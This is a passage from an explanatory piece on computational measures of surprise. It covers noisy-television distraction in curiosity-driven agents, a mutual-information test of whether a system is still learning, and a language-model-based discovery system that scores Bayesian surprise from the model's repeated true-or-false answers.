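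Recent experiments suggest that such substitutes help. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid of 900 squares, half of which show something predictable and half of which show random noise. The rewards it compares include two that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, one for prediction error and one for improvement in prediction. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for error had an average error of 7.1 on the predictable squares, compared with 2.9 for the agent rewarded for improvement.

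Being distracted by a noisy television does not always ruin an agent's performance. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent rewarded for novelty with one that only tries to reach a given goal. With a noisy television in one room, the novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long there as the other agent. Its success rate fell by about 11% and the other agent's by 8%, so the extra time in that room had only a modest effect on success.

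The problem was still a standard test in 2026. *CIG* (2026) builds puzzles in which the floor in front of the agent changes to random colours whenever the agent uses its "drop" action. The agent controls when the noise appears but not what it looks like. This version of the problem is the most likely to trap an agent that seeks prediction errors.

### Surprise over a whole batch of observations

*Mutual Information Surprise* proposes measuring whether a system is still learning, rather than scoring single events. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing a system's input reduces uncertainty about its output. It is 3.3 bits if the output is always the last digit of the input and all digits are equally common, and zero if the output is a random digit. The proposed measure is the change in estimated mutual information after a batch of new observations.

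The estimate drifts a little even when nothing has changed, so the paper derives a range for this drift and counts any result outside it as a surprise. With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and a 10% risk of a false alarm, the range is −0.37 to 0.89 bits. The paper tests the measure on the last-digit rule, starting from 100 observations.

| New data | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| A wider range of inputs, same rule | Within the range |
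| One input and its output, 100 times over | Below it |
| A wider range of inputs, random outputs | Below it |
| Only inputs far from all earlier ones | Above it |
| Outputs follow the rule after a random start | Above it |
| A new region with new output values | Above it |

The paper's theory predicts these results. Shannon and Bayesian surprise mostly jumped about or rose steadily without distinguishing the cases. Distinguishing them is useful to an engineer monitoring a machine, but the paper's measure is far from the everyday idea of surprise. It counts a hundred repetitions of one observation as surprising, though they would bore a person. It also needs at least two new observations, so it cannot score a green BMW or a brick through the window. The paper criticises Bayesian surprise for giving low scores to events such as the discovery of the J particle, whose unusually long life would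 barely change a physicist's well-established beliefs, but its own method would not react to a single such event either.

The paper's larger test is a simulated pollution map in which new sources appear every 50 steps. Sensors take ten readings per step, and a program estimates the rest of the map. A supervising program checks for mutual information surprise and responds by changing where the sensors take readings or by separating old data from new. It cut the average error by 24% to 76%, depending on the method used to choose sensor locations. Without it, the same methods did worse even with 25 readings per step.

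A rival supervisor did far worse than no supervisor at all. It added up the Shannon surprise of successive readings and discarded the old data when the total reached about 3.3 bits. Any four tosses of a fair coin would reach that total, so the supervisor discarded data constantly.

### Asking a language model what it believes

Bayesian surprise needs an observer with beliefs, and researchers have recently used language models as the observer. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches a dataset for surprising findings. A language model, GPT-4o, proposes a hypothesis, writes a program to test it and analyses the result. The system then uses the surprise from each test to decide which line of inquiry to pursue.

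To measure the model's belief, the system asks it several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. It treats the answers like tosses of Fay's coin. Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 beforehand and once out of 10 afterwards. The system starts from an even belief, adds the first ten answers, and gets an average belief of 75%. Adding the second ten lowers it to 45%. The Bayesian surprise, with the later belief first, is 3.5 bits.

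A change counts only if the average belief reaches or crosses 50%. If the model had answered "true" five times afterwards, the average would have fallen to 64%. That is a Bayesian surprise of 0.7 bits, but the system would have ignored it. This condition brings Bayesian surprise closer to commitment, because the evidence has to go against what the model was inclined to believe. But the inclination can be slight, since a model that goes from six "true" answers to four also counts as surprised.

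The researchers ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, allowing it up to 500 hypotheses for each dataset. It found between 5% and 29% more surprises than other search methods. They then asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in scientific and technical subjects to judge more than 500 hypotheses, with three people judging each one.

| What the search rewarded | Share that surprised people |
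|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise with a change of side | 67% |
| The model answering that the hypothesis is surprising | 11% |
| The model answering that it is interesting | 15% |
| The model answering that it is useful | 21% |

Changes in the model's answers thus predicted human surprise much better than the model's own judgments of what was surprising. People rated the findings from all four searches as about equally useful, at 78% to 80%, so usefulness cannot explain why one search surprised them so much more often. The 67% figure covers only findings that the search turned up, not the surprising ones it missed. The judges also disagreed with one another fairly often. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o, and a model with more knowledge may change its answers in response to different findings.

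The model's switch from mostly answering "true" to mostly answering "false" means more than the number of bits, which depends on how many times the system asks. If the model answered "true" 80 times out of 100 beforehand and 10 times out of 100 afterwards, instead of 8 out of 10 and then 1 out of 10, the Bayesian surprise would be 37 bits instead of 3.5. The model would have no more information, but its measured commitment would be much firmer. The counts also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. A model that gives the same answer every time may be sure of it, or may have a low temperature.

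The pooled answers can also misrepresent the model's current answer. If it answers "true" ten times out of ten and then "false" ten times out of ten, the system records a final belief of 50%, although the model has completely reversed its answer.

The method also does not show that the model feels anything or notices that it was wrong. The system compares the two sets of answers, so the model does not have to. Davidson held that surprise requires an awareness that one's earlier belief was false, so on his view the model itself would have to make the comparison.
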